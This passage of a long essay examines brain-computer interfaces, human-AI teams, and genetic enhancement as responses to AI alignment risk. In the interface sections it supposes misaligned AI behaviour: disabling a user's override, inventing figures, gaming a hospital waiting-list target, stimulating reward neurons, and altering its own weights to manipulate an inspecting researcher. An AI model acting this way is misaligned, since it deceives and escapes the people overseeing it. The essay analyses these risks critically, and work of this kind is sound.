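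The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, calls the comparison "leaky" for a related reason. A misaligned AI would be a more intelligent optimiser than the person, with different goals, and the limbic system has no such advantage over the cortex. Musk could answer that he compares the AI to the cortex, which is more intelligent than the limbic system. But the AI would already be fully developed when it was joined to the person, whereas the cortex develops together with the limbic system.

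Engineers could try to repair the analogy by training an AI from scratch on its user's own reward signals. This would be direct alignment with an unusual source of data, and it would have a familiar problem. A system trained to produce a signal may find a way to produce it without doing what the signal was meant to encourage. If its only task were to satisfy the limbic system, an AI with access to the brain could stimulate the relevant neurons all day. Even the cortex does not always do what the limbic system trains it to do, since people diet when they are hungry and use contraception.

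Musk said a compliant third layer is what might happen "in a benign scenario", which again assumes that the AI is already safe. In July 2026 he said he expected that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026).

### An AI that carries out requests

How much control a person keeps also depends on what the AI does. In the simplest design, the AI is a tool. For example, a traveller thinks about getting a refund for a cancelled flight, the decoder turns her brain activity into a request, and the AI plans the steps, carries them out and reports back. Kao (2025), in *Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots*, presents an early, related design in which AI software helps the user control the interface.

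The person supplies the overall goal, and the AI fills in whatever the request leaves out, including which methods are acceptable. She can check the request before sending it and the result when it comes back, but checking the thousands of steps in between would slow the AI to her own pace.

A hospital manager joined to an AI might ask for shorter waiting lists. The AI could shorten them by sending patients such confusing letters that many fail to reply and lose their places. If the manager checked whether the decoder had read her intention correctly and whether the lists were shorter, she would find no problem. A deceptive system could do worse by inventing the figures.

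An implant does little to keep a person in charge of an AI, because it leaves them with the same means of supervision as before. As niplav points out, someone at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its network and study its decisions, so most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. That helps, but only by a constant factor. If an implant makes supervisors twice as effective, an AI that becomes twice as capable cancels the gain.

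The link might work better as a way to monitor the AI. A supervisor with an implant might be able to follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice it planning something undesirable, but someone would first have to translate the AI's internal processes into terms a person can understand. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models, already work on that problem without implants.

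Designers might also let the user override the AI's decisions directly from her brain. A misaligned AI would then have a reason to disable the override, since almost any goal is easier to reach when nobody can interfere. This objection assumes that the AI maximises something, an assumption niplav makes because the alternatives lack a satisfactory mathematical description. An AI that pursued its goals less relentlessly might leave the override alone, but building a capable AI that reliably behaves that way is itself an alignment problem.

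### An AI that shapes what the person sees and wants

An AI adviser influences a person before she decides. It tracks what she looks at and how her brain responds, then chooses which facts, memories or sensations to bring to her attention. She still thinks and decides, but she may never give the AI an order, because its advice arrives as part of her own thinking.

A person joined to an AI starts with her own goals, but the AI influences what she later wants. She can test its advice against her judgement, memory and sense of what matters, and the AI influences these too. Urban says approvingly that when she and the AI disagree, "the debate will feel like thinking." But people are warier of a salesman's suggestions than of their own ideas, and this design would remove the cue they use to tell the two apart.

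A misaligned adviser would therefore fail without the person noticing. For example, a man's adviser might come from a company that profits when he moves house. Over two years, it draws his attention to the noise from the road and brings up pleasant memories of the coast whenever he feels tired. He sells his house, is glad he did, and believes the idea was his own.

The man even meets Kitamura's condition for genuine consent, since every step of his decision happened in his own brain. But this protects him only if he can also trust what the machine puts there.

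Even an AI that can only read the brain could do some of this through a screen. It would learn which phrases made him relax and which made him suspicious, and could adjust its advice accordingly. niplav describes a hypothetical AI that knows a researcher is inspecting its network and changes its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that what she sees manipulates her. It might, for example, make itself appear to be suffering from lack of contact with the world.

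Both the tool and the adviser are safe only if the AI already wants to help. Carl Shulman, who writes on AI risk, doubts that the implant would then be worth having. In Shulman (2023), *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, he argues that an AI trying to help would understand its user very well through ordinary speech, and that nobody should give an AI they don't trust access to their brain. In another comment, quoted beneath niplav's essay, he writes that creating aligned AGI through brain interfaces requires an aligned AGI to link with "and so is superfluous". The only remaining case for merging is Musk's smaller hope of going along for the ride once AI is safe.

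### An AI that does most of the thinking

The most ambitious design makes the person one component of a larger mind. *We have to Upgrade*, the post Shulman was replying to, presents something like this as a hope. It argues that people can't keep control of AGI as they are now, and suggests they might become "something like the amygdala of the neo-neo-cortex".

In one version, which niplav describes without endorsing, the AI presents possible outcomes, the person's brain signals how desirable each one is, and the AI looks for ways to bring about the ones she rates highest. Her ratings set the goals, but the AI chooses which outcomes she sees, and she may not understand them well enough to rate them. A misaligned AI could leave out options it didn't want her to choose, or describe a bad one attractively.

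In another version, people would make the long-term plans, where misalignment would do the most harm, and the AI would handle only short-term steps. This seems the most promising arrangement, because it keeps the AI from pursuing distant goals of its own. But the human planner would be the slowest part of the system, so a competitor who left the planner out would have an advantage. The planner would also depend on the AI for information about the situation, and if that information were false, her plans could fail even though she made them herself.

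As the AI improves, the person's share of the thinking shrinks. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that the electronic part of such a hybrid would dwarf the biological part and leave a mind hardly different from a pure AGI (cited in a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015, excerpted beneath niplav's essay). Shulman similarly argues that research keeps improving the AI while the brain stays much the same, so the pair become "basically AI systems".

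Sotala and Yampolskiy think the outcome depends on what people add to the brain. An extension that was built on the brain's own architecture and merged with it gradually might leave someone roughly human and preserve her values. Programs very unlike a brain could change how the original brain worked and give her what Sotala and Yampolskiy call "cyborg values". They also report Bostrom's speculation that one skill after another might be handed over to modules with no consciousness, until people no longer experienced anything.

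A person joined to an AI might be left able only to veto its decisions, rate them or watch. If the AI is misaligned, it has the same reason to get around her veto as it would have to disable a human override if it were a separate tool. It also controls most of the mind she would need to notice this.

### Brain signals as evidence about values

Long separates merger from two other uses of brain interfaces. Enhancement would make people more intelligent, including those who work on alignment. "Alignment aid" would use brain recordings to improve the methods for training AI. It would not need to send signals into the brain, and it might work with sensors outside the skull. Long thinks merger would take breakthroughs in materials and surgery. He adapted the division from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg, and most of the detailed ideas came from conversations with the AI safety researcher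 Evan Hubinger.

Training AI on brain activity is attractive because developers now learn about human values mainly from what people write and which answers they prefer, and both leave out a great deal. A volunteer who clicks "approve" may be delighted or just tired, and her brain activity might show which. In the discussion beneath Long's post, one reader imagines a joke that scores 4 out of 10 for approval, 6 for cringe, 1 for grossness and 7 for being funny. Hardly anyone could report on fifteen such scales at once, though their brain may register them all.

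Long also suggests training a model to imitate both the sentences a person produces and some of the brain activity behind them. The model might then process those sentences in a more human way, rather than using alien concepts that happen to give the same answers. Brain data could also narrow down explanations of behaviour. For example, a man who gives to charity in public may care about the recipients or about his reputation, and an AI can't tell which from his donations alone.

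Someone first has to work out what the signals mean. To recognise disgust, researchers would probably have to show volunteers disgusting things, ask how they felt and train a decoder to match the recordings to the answers. The decoder would depend on the same self-reports it was supposed to improve on. Scalp sensors also get poor readings from some of the relevant structures, which lie deep in the brain. Long doesn't know whether the result would beat asking people to rate answers from 1 to 10, and he mentions cheaper sources of extra information, such as facial expressions, heart rate and pupil size. As a sensible first test, Hubinger proposed estimating how much data, excluding noise, half an hour of brain recording gives compared with half an hour of typing.

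Even with better decoding, a person's reactions would not always reflect her values. People can feel disgust at a surgical operation and still approve of it completely. niplav doubts that the brain stores what a person wants for its own sake separately from what she wants as a means to something else, at least in a form an AI system could use.

More data could even make some designs less safe. In one proposed method, an AI learns a person's goals by watching her, and it accepts correction because it is still unsure what she wants. Another reader of Long's post points out that once the AI can predict her accurately, her objections give it no new information and it stops deferring to her. If the AI is confident but wrong about what she wants, she can no longer correct it.

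A more basic objection is that understanding human values isn't the hard part. A reply in the forum thread *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* defines the alignment problem as "making cognition aimable at all". A very capable AI might, like a con artist, know exactly what people value without caring about it. Brain data would help an AI learn what people value, but it wouldn't make the AI care unless developers also had a reliable way to turn that knowledge into the AI's goals.

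Using brain interfaces to aid alignment is still a better research proposal than merger, because someone could test it soon and drop it if it failed. Long calls his own ideas "very sketchy" and recommends small experiments with existing headsets. After collecting the arguments on all uses of brain interfaces, niplav raised an estimate of their value for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but still considered interpretability work more promising.

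### Manipulation, theft and political control

A write channel exposes a person to anyone who can use it, including the AI. niplav argues that people have some resistance to manipulation through speech because their ancestors lived among people who tried it. Humans have evolved no comparable resistance to hostile signals from an electrode. Limiting the AI to sending a few bits to a small region of the brain would help less than it seems, because brain regions affect one another, and would also make the link less useful.

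Criminals could attack through the same channel. Rafferty (2021) collects earlier warnings that hackers might steal passwords, blackmail users with their private thoughts or interfere with a device that a patient's health depends on. Some of the means of coercion have existed for decades. Experiments published as early as 1969 used electrical stimulation of the brain to produce movements, emotions and pain.

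Privacy is at risk even when a device only reads brain activity. Rafferty cites a 2018 study in which a consumer-grade headset detected that people had seen something they couldn't consciously remember. Companies have a reason to keep such recordings, which they can use to improve their products, and governments can demand them. AE Studio's *BCI* warns that firms funded by advertising might respond to people's private desires by showing them ads for things that would satisfy them.

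Rafferty's own argument is that brain implants could entrench dictatorships. Dictators fall partly because they can't tell who secretly opposes them, and an implant in every citizen could expose disloyal thoughts before anyone acted on them. The regime could then use brain stimulation to punish those thoughts or prevent people from feeling anger at the state. A regime that was safe from its own people, and had nuclear weapons to deter invaders, might last indefinitely. Democracies would still sometimes collapse, as they do today, but no country could return to democracy afterward.

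The long-run share of democracies depends heavily on whether collapsed ones recover. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one democracy in ten collapses each century. If none returns, about 35 per cent of the original democracies remain after a thousand years, and about 12 per cent after two thousand. If one dictatorship in ten also becomes a democracy each century, the world eventually settles at about half democracies and half dictatorships.

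The claim that nobody could ever recover is the weakest part of the argument. Rafferty writes of detecting dissent "without fail", which no device in the human trials comes close to doing. The regime would have to implant and maintain devices in almost everyone, and the officials who ran the system could turn it against their rivals or their leader. Still, even an unreliable system might frighten people into obedience, and a government that had persuaded its citizens to accept implants as a defence against AI would already have installed most of the devices.

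Rafferty considers bans, social stigma, promoting read-only devices, and disabling implants with electromagnetic pulses, but concludes that it is unclear what defences would succeed. Read-only devices would prevent forced stimulation but not surveillance. Shulman sees a possible benefit in this kind of monitoring, because American and Chinese leaders might use it to prove that they were telling the truth about an AGI treaty. Those leaders would take the test voluntarily, unlike the citizens Rafferty describes.

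### Whether the merged being would be the same person

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether a volunteer who accepted all these dangers would even survive the merger. Many enthusiasts hold that a person is a pattern of information processing, which could continue in a different material. Schneider objects that a machine could run two copies of the same pattern, and they can't both be the original person. Enhancement also changes the pattern, and nobody has said how much of it can change before the person is gone. If electronic parts turn out not to support consciousness, someone who replaced enough of her brain with them would stop having experiences while her body kept talking. Schneider doesn't claim to know the answers, but she thinks people should be cautious because philosophers can't rule out that the procedure would kill them.

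Andy Clark and David Chalmers take a more favorable view of combining minds and machines in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Their conditions are that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and endorsed the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that the last is necessary.

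On this view, something can be part of a person's mind whether or not it is inside the skull. Oreskovic reported that Kurzweil says he wants to merge the smartphone with the brain, which would move something that may already be part of its owner's mind. People survive gaining and losing such parts of their minds all the time.

But only Otto writes in his notebook. If a company could revise its pages overnight, he would still trust them automatically, so the company could choose some of his beliefs. An AI component is more like this revisable notebook, because it produces conclusions its user has never endorsed and its maker can update it. Clark and Chalmers could call such tampering an injury to Otto himself, which would be a good reason to forbid it. Even so, counting an AI as part of a person doesn't give it that person's goals, just as a tumour can be part of someone's body and still harm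 their health.

Kitamura avoids Schneider's question by assuming that only added brain tissue puts identity at risk. In his model, a machine poses no such risk however much of the thinking it does. Schneider's doubts apply at least as strongly to the machine, and a model that included them would no longer give a reason to prefer a mixture of tissue and electronics to tissue alone.

The volunteer's survival and other people's safety are also separate questions. A merged being that kept all of the volunteer's values might treat other people well even if Schneider is right to fear that the merger would kill the volunteer. Or the volunteer might survive by every philosopher's test but come out wanting what the company wants.

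## People working with AI through ordinary tools

Most people who use AI do so through a screen or by voice. This spares them many of the dangers of a merger, since they can close the program, show its advice to a colleague or switch to another company's product. Researchers can also measure this form of augmentation most easily in healthy people at work. Their results help show whether people still add anything to a capable AI system and whether they keep the skills to do so.

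### Steering a language model by hand

Companies usually sell language models as assistants that follow instructions. *Cyborgism* (Kees and Janus, 2023) proposes that alignment researchers instead work with base models, which have learned only to predict how a text continues and haven't had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. A base model has no settled goal. It might continue the same page as a proof, a joke or a criticism of the proof, and it easily drifts off topic. Kees and Janus think this makes it a poor assistant but a good source of unusual ideas if a person directs it.

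Kees and Janus's main example of a suitable tool is Loom, a program that displays a model's text as a branching tree. A researcher might write the opening of an argument and ask for five continuations. She deletes three that drift off topic, follows the fourth for a page, then goes back and tries the fifth. After months of this, she has a feel for which openings produce useful text. They call the human and model together a cyborg only if "the human is the only one steering". Participants in two training programmes for AI safety researchers were working on the idea in 2023, according to *The Compleat Cybornaut*.

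Kees and Janus object to delegating research to autonomous agents because an agent brings its own preferences, which nobody can properly inspect. Turning a base model into a reliable research assistant would also mean teaching it to pursue a goal over a long period, an ability that a dangerous agent needs. They hope to get useful work out of AI without hastening the arrival of such agents.

Kees and Janus acknowledge that the plan could fail and that much of the evidence for it is anecdotal. Users will also be tempted to automate the steering, just as engineers make a missile more accurate by giving it a computer that corrects its course. A company could use records of which branches researchers keep or delete to help train a model to make those choices by itself. Kees and Janus worry most that any tool that speeds up alignment research could equally help people who are building more capable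 AI, which they call the "weakest link" in their case. They suggest restricting access and avoiding public demonstrations, though they expect the most effective methods to be the hardest to contain. If the risk grew too large, they would want the project shut down.

The user also probably wouldn't be the only one steering, because she can choose only among the continuations the model offers. A base model has no goal to steer her towards, but hundreds of small choices could still lead her to a conclusion she wouldn't have reached alone. Meanwhile, software developers have moved towards agents that complete whole tasks, the direction Kees and Janus wanted to avoid.

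### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people playing in partnership with machines that were overtaking them. Garry Kasparov, who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. He drew the first match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov in 1998. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments were open to people, programs and teams of both, and players called these teams centaurs. Two amateurs who were good at using chess software won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters.

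*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place in these tournaments, even though the programs were already stronger than any human. Hardware also played a part, since one winning entry used the supercomputer Hydra. But in 2005 Arno Nickel, a leading correspondence player, beat Hydra 2½–½ using ordinary software on a PC, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *What is the longest game ever played in Correspondence in ICCF Championship?*.

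The people in these teams knew which program to trust in which kind of position, and they could look for plans whose benefits lay further ahead than the program could calculate. Jon Edwards, an American correspondence champion, gives an example from 2017 in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Before a game against the Russian champion, he found a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece. Programs rated it badly unless they searched deeply, because its benefit appeared only four moves later. Edwards used the computer to confirm his idea, played the move and won.

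In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by computers in the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. When he ranked the performances by how often their moves matched the program's, the freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places, but when he ranked them by the average size of their mistakes, they took slightly less than half. So the typical team may have been only about as good as a computer, while the best teams were good enough to win tournaments. Neither measure is perfect, because both would penalize a brilliant human move that the program misjudged.

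By 2017 the advantage was disappearing. In a freestyle event that year called the Ultimate Challenge, a program won and the best centaur came third. Neural-network programs, which learn to evaluate positions from examples, then removed much of the remaining advantage. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any software, Edwards had won a 1996 tournament with nine more wins than losses. He won the 32nd world championship (2020 to 2022) with two wins and fourteen draws, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Of the 136 games in that final, 119 were draws, and one competitor lost 13 of the other 17.

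Edwards describes a game from the final in which he still had a plan of his own. He spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a pawn and believed he could eventually force a win. But the win would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50, so he tried something else and drew.

The next championship had already produced 55 draws by November 2023, according to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum. One player in the thread argued that losses are the human's fault, for trying an odd opening or giving the computer too little time. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reported that software now even chooses between programs that disagree.

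People may still be contributing something to a team that only draws, because even a slightly better team will draw when both sides play almost perfectly. Organisers of computer tournaments avoid this problem by making the programs start from risky, unbalanced positions, as The Spectator explains. The same method could test whether a centaur still beats a program running alone on equal hardware. Until somebody runs that test, the records support only the conclusion that any remaining human advantage is too small to win games.

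Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated teams to study why the advantage fades. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate a fairly strong amateur, with Leela, a program that learned by playing itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" chose between them. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with half a point for a draw.

| Player or manager, with Maia and Leela about equal | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
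| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by an expert chess program | 0.48–0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The expert program was a poor manager, even though at its strongest setting it would have scored 0.94 playing alone. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but two weaker players had to finish. The trained network did better by learning which positions suited which partner.

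Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions. With the weakest of these, both managers still improved on Leela alone, but with the other two, neither did. The oracle still gained considerably, mostly by using Maia's move at a few critical points. Maia was therefore still suggesting some good moves, but neither realistic manager could tell them from the bad ones. Maia is only a rough stand-in for a person, who can think ahead and learn, and the oracle unfairly knew how the opponent would reply. Still, the simulation suggests that a team can lose the ability to use a person's good ideas well before the person runs out of them.

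### When two judgements are worse than one

Outside chess, most of the evidence comes from short experiments in which people make decisions with advice from an AI system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

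Whether people and AI did better together depended heavily on which was better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent. When people made the final decision with the AI's help, accuracy was 69 per cent. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) uses this experiment to show that people who are weak at a task are also poor at supervising an AI that does it. In another experiment, on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent and the AI 73, and together they reached 90. The people who knew more about the task were also better at judging when to ignore the AI's advice.

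A little arithmetic shows how a supervisor can do harm:

**team accuracy = a + d × (p − q)**

Here a is the AI's accuracy on its own, d is the share of cases in which the person overrides it, p is how often the person is right in those cases, and q is how often the AI is right in them. The person helps only if p is greater than q. Suppose people in the hotel experiment overrode the AI on one review in five. For accuracy to fall from 73 to 69 per cent, they must have been right in 40 per cent of those cases and the AI in the other 60 per cent.

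Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though this result is less certain because only a small share of the experiments involved creative tasks. A writer can take one good paragraph from a draft and discard the rest, but someone classifying a review has to accept or reject a single answer. MIT Sloan lists creative work with generative AI among the uses most likely to benefit from people and AI working together.

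All of these experiments are now more than three years old, and the systems in them were much weaker than today's. Their design may also have put people at a disadvantage. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the same studies and argues that most of them gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Teams did relatively better in studies where people were told after each decision whether they had been right. Explanations of the AI's reasoning tended to help when people also received this feedback and to hurt when they did not, presumably because a plausible explanation persuades people whether or not the answer is correct.

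This weakens the conclusion that people generally worsen AI's performance. But p must still exceed q, because people can only learn from feedback to recognise an AI system's mistakes while it makes enough of them to learn from.

### How much more people produce

Programmers have used AI tools more intensively than most workers. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

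METR ran another trial from August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reported that the ten who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits in 4 per cent less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated the gain at 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot.

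These numbers are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Because these tasks and developers are missing, METR treats its results as very weak evidence about the size of the gain.

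Surveys, by contrast, tend to overstate how much AI helps people. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how much the developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's benefit.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a software company's records of 802 developers over 28 months instead of self-reports. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April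 2026.

Part of that rise would have happened anyway, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. By their preferred estimate, developers using AI as heavily as they did in April 2026 produced 1.46 times as much. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. But they chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how valuable the new code was.

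The gains were about 44 per cent in newer parts of the company's code, but 12 per cent in parts dating from before 2022, and the smaller estimate could have been due to chance. This may help to explain METR's first result, because those developers were also working on established projects. Someone who has looked after the same program for years knows things about it that nobody wrote down, and an AI tool lacks that knowledge. However, the newer code also used more modern technology, which could also explain the difference.

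Checking the work became the bottleneck. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI, and each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89, while AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from 19. Human reviewers wrote at least one comment on 21 per cent, down from 39.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes to open-source code written by people together with AI were accepted without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, including many AI developers. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did, but this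 gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

None of this proves the code got worse. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. But a person who has an AI system write code keeps control mainly by checking it. If she approves it unread, she is in the same position as the hospital manager who looked only at the length of the waiting list.

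### Losing the ability to do without it

A supervisor needs to understand the work, and people usually gain that understanding by doing it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI's effect on learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot interface to GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version that had teachers' notes on each problem and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only their textbooks and notes.

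During practice, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group, and those with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. When everybody then sat an exam without AI, the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, but the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less. Hints evidently prevented the harm, but even the tutor group's much higher practice scores brought no measurable gain in what students could do alone.

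Experienced professionals may lose skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies to look for growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious areas on the screen, but used it for only some patients. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without it in the three months after.

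Every doctor in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't account for the drop. However, the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. The centres also carried out many more examinations in the later period, counting those done with AI, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some of the difference. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then tested them all without it, would give stronger evidence.

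*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) drew far more public attention, though its evidence was weaker. The researchers assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no help, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest coordination between brain areas. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members couldn't accurately quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

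News reports that ChatGPT damages the brain went well beyond these findings. Weaker coordination may just mean that the writers were making less effort, as people do when they use a calculator. Only 18 people returned for the fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. The paper was released as a preprint, before peer review. It shows fairly well that people remember little of a text they didn't compose, which matters if they will later have to defend or correct it.

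A similar problem occurs in software development. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The developers with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, against 67 per cent for the others. Those who asked the AI to explain ideas did better than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

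In the better designs, the person thinks through the problem before seeing an answer, or at least has to understand the answer afterwards. A tutor can hold back the solution. A hospital could let doctors examine some patients without AI and then tell them what they missed. Feedback in Vaccaro's experiments similarly helped people judge when to trust the AI. Such measures slow the work down, so a company that measures productivity by pull requests has little reason to adopt them.

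### When the person still adds something

Neither METR nor He and colleagues had an AI system do the developers' work alone, so their studies can't show whether a person using the tool does better than the tool alone. Chess and the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues do include that comparison. In both, people helped when they had knowledge the machine lacked and could tell when it mattered.

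The requirement gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 990 right, a careful supervisor might spot all ten errors but wrongly override 20 correct decisions, so the team ends up with twice as many errors as the AI alone. The same supervisor would be very valuable with an AI that made 200 errors, even if she caught only half of them. Her judgement is equally good in both cases, but the better AI makes so few errors that her own mistakes outnumber them. If she has also lost practice, she will catch fewer of the AI's errors.

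Chess is unusual because its rules define winning. A software company has to decide what to build, and a researcher has to decide which question is worth years of work, so people in open-ended jobs may be able to contribute by setting goals long after a machine surpasses them at every technical step. But setting a goal is useful only if they can also recognise whether the result achieves it. For a complicated program or an alignment proof, that takes expertise that people tend to lose when they delegate the work.

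Ordinary tools can strengthen people as long as the AI is good enough to help but still makes mistakes that people can find. In chess, this period lasted roughly from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s. In research, it could last longer because problems are less well defined, or end sooner because companies now spend far more on AI than anyone spent on chess programs. An employer or laboratory could check whether it is still in this period by giving the same tasks to the AI alone, the person alone and both together, and repeating the comparison with each new model.

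## Raising human intelligence through genetics

Genetic methods are meant to improve the brain itself, usually by influencing the DNA a child starts life with, whereas software can take over much of a person's work without making them cleverer. Supporters of genetic methods want strong amplification, an increase of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more. Benson-Tilsen believes that a good outcome from AGI depends on solving philosophical problems that people alive today can't solve in the few decades available. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* he sets the goal of creating many people who are seven standard deviations above average. A standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ, is 15 points on the usual IQ scale, so the goal is an IQ of about 205. By chance, roughly one person in a trillion would be that intelligent, and far fewer than a trillion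 people have ever lived.

Engineers who wanted to improve thinking with an implant would first have to learn how thinking works. Genetics may let researchers skip this step. Billions of people carry different combinations of genetic variants, and researchers can look for the variants that are more common in people with high test scores without knowing what each one does in the brain. Benson-Tilsen calls this copying nature's work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, also saw this advantage. According to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), repeated genetic selection might be the only method besides brain emulation strong enough to change the odds of getting safe AI first, but MIRI couldn't tell whether it would improve or worsen them.

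### Predicting intelligence from DNA

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from differences in their genes. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the heritability of IQ is between 60 and 80 per cent. Heritability describes a particular population in particular conditions, so it would fall if children's schooling or nutrition became more unequal. It also doesn't identify which genes are responsible.

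To find genetic variants linked to intelligence, geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and record which variants are more common in people with slightly higher IQ scores. Thousands of variants matter, and each has a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds up these effects for one person. For example, if each copy of a variant is linked to an extra 0.05 IQ points, a person with two copies gets 0.1 points added to their score.

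Researchers judge a polygenic score by R², the share of the variation in a trait that it explains. The score for IQ that Karavani and colleagues tested on 919 young Greek men explained 4.3 per cent, while their score for height explained 24.3 per cent in another group. Benson-Tilsen cites a newer score for IQ that explains more than 12 per cent. That is far below the heritability of IQ, partly because the samples are too small to measure every effect and partly because much of the variation comes from rare variants that the usual methods miss.

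A genetic score that is accurate in the general population may still be poor at predicting differences between siblings. Parents who carry variants associated with education tend to pass them on and also to keep more books at home, so the score's accuracy across a population partly reflects the home environment. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so a couple choosing among them benefits only from the part of the prediction that comes from the genes themselves.

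Researchers can measure this loss by testing whether the sibling with the higher score is also more intelligent. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that a company measured an effect of about 0.40 between families and 0.36 within them, a loss of only a tenth. These figures need independent confirmation, since the model is proprietary and Aporia is a magazine sympathetic to this kind of work.

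### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can remove a few cells from each, read their DNA, calculate a polygenic score and implant the embryo with the highest score first. The expected gain over choosing an embryo at random is roughly:

**gain in IQ points = i × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)**

Here i is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws beats the average. The formula halves R² because siblings' scores have half the variance of those in the general population. With ten embryos, i is about 1.54. If the score explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ (R² = 0.12), the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.06, or about 5.7 IQ points.

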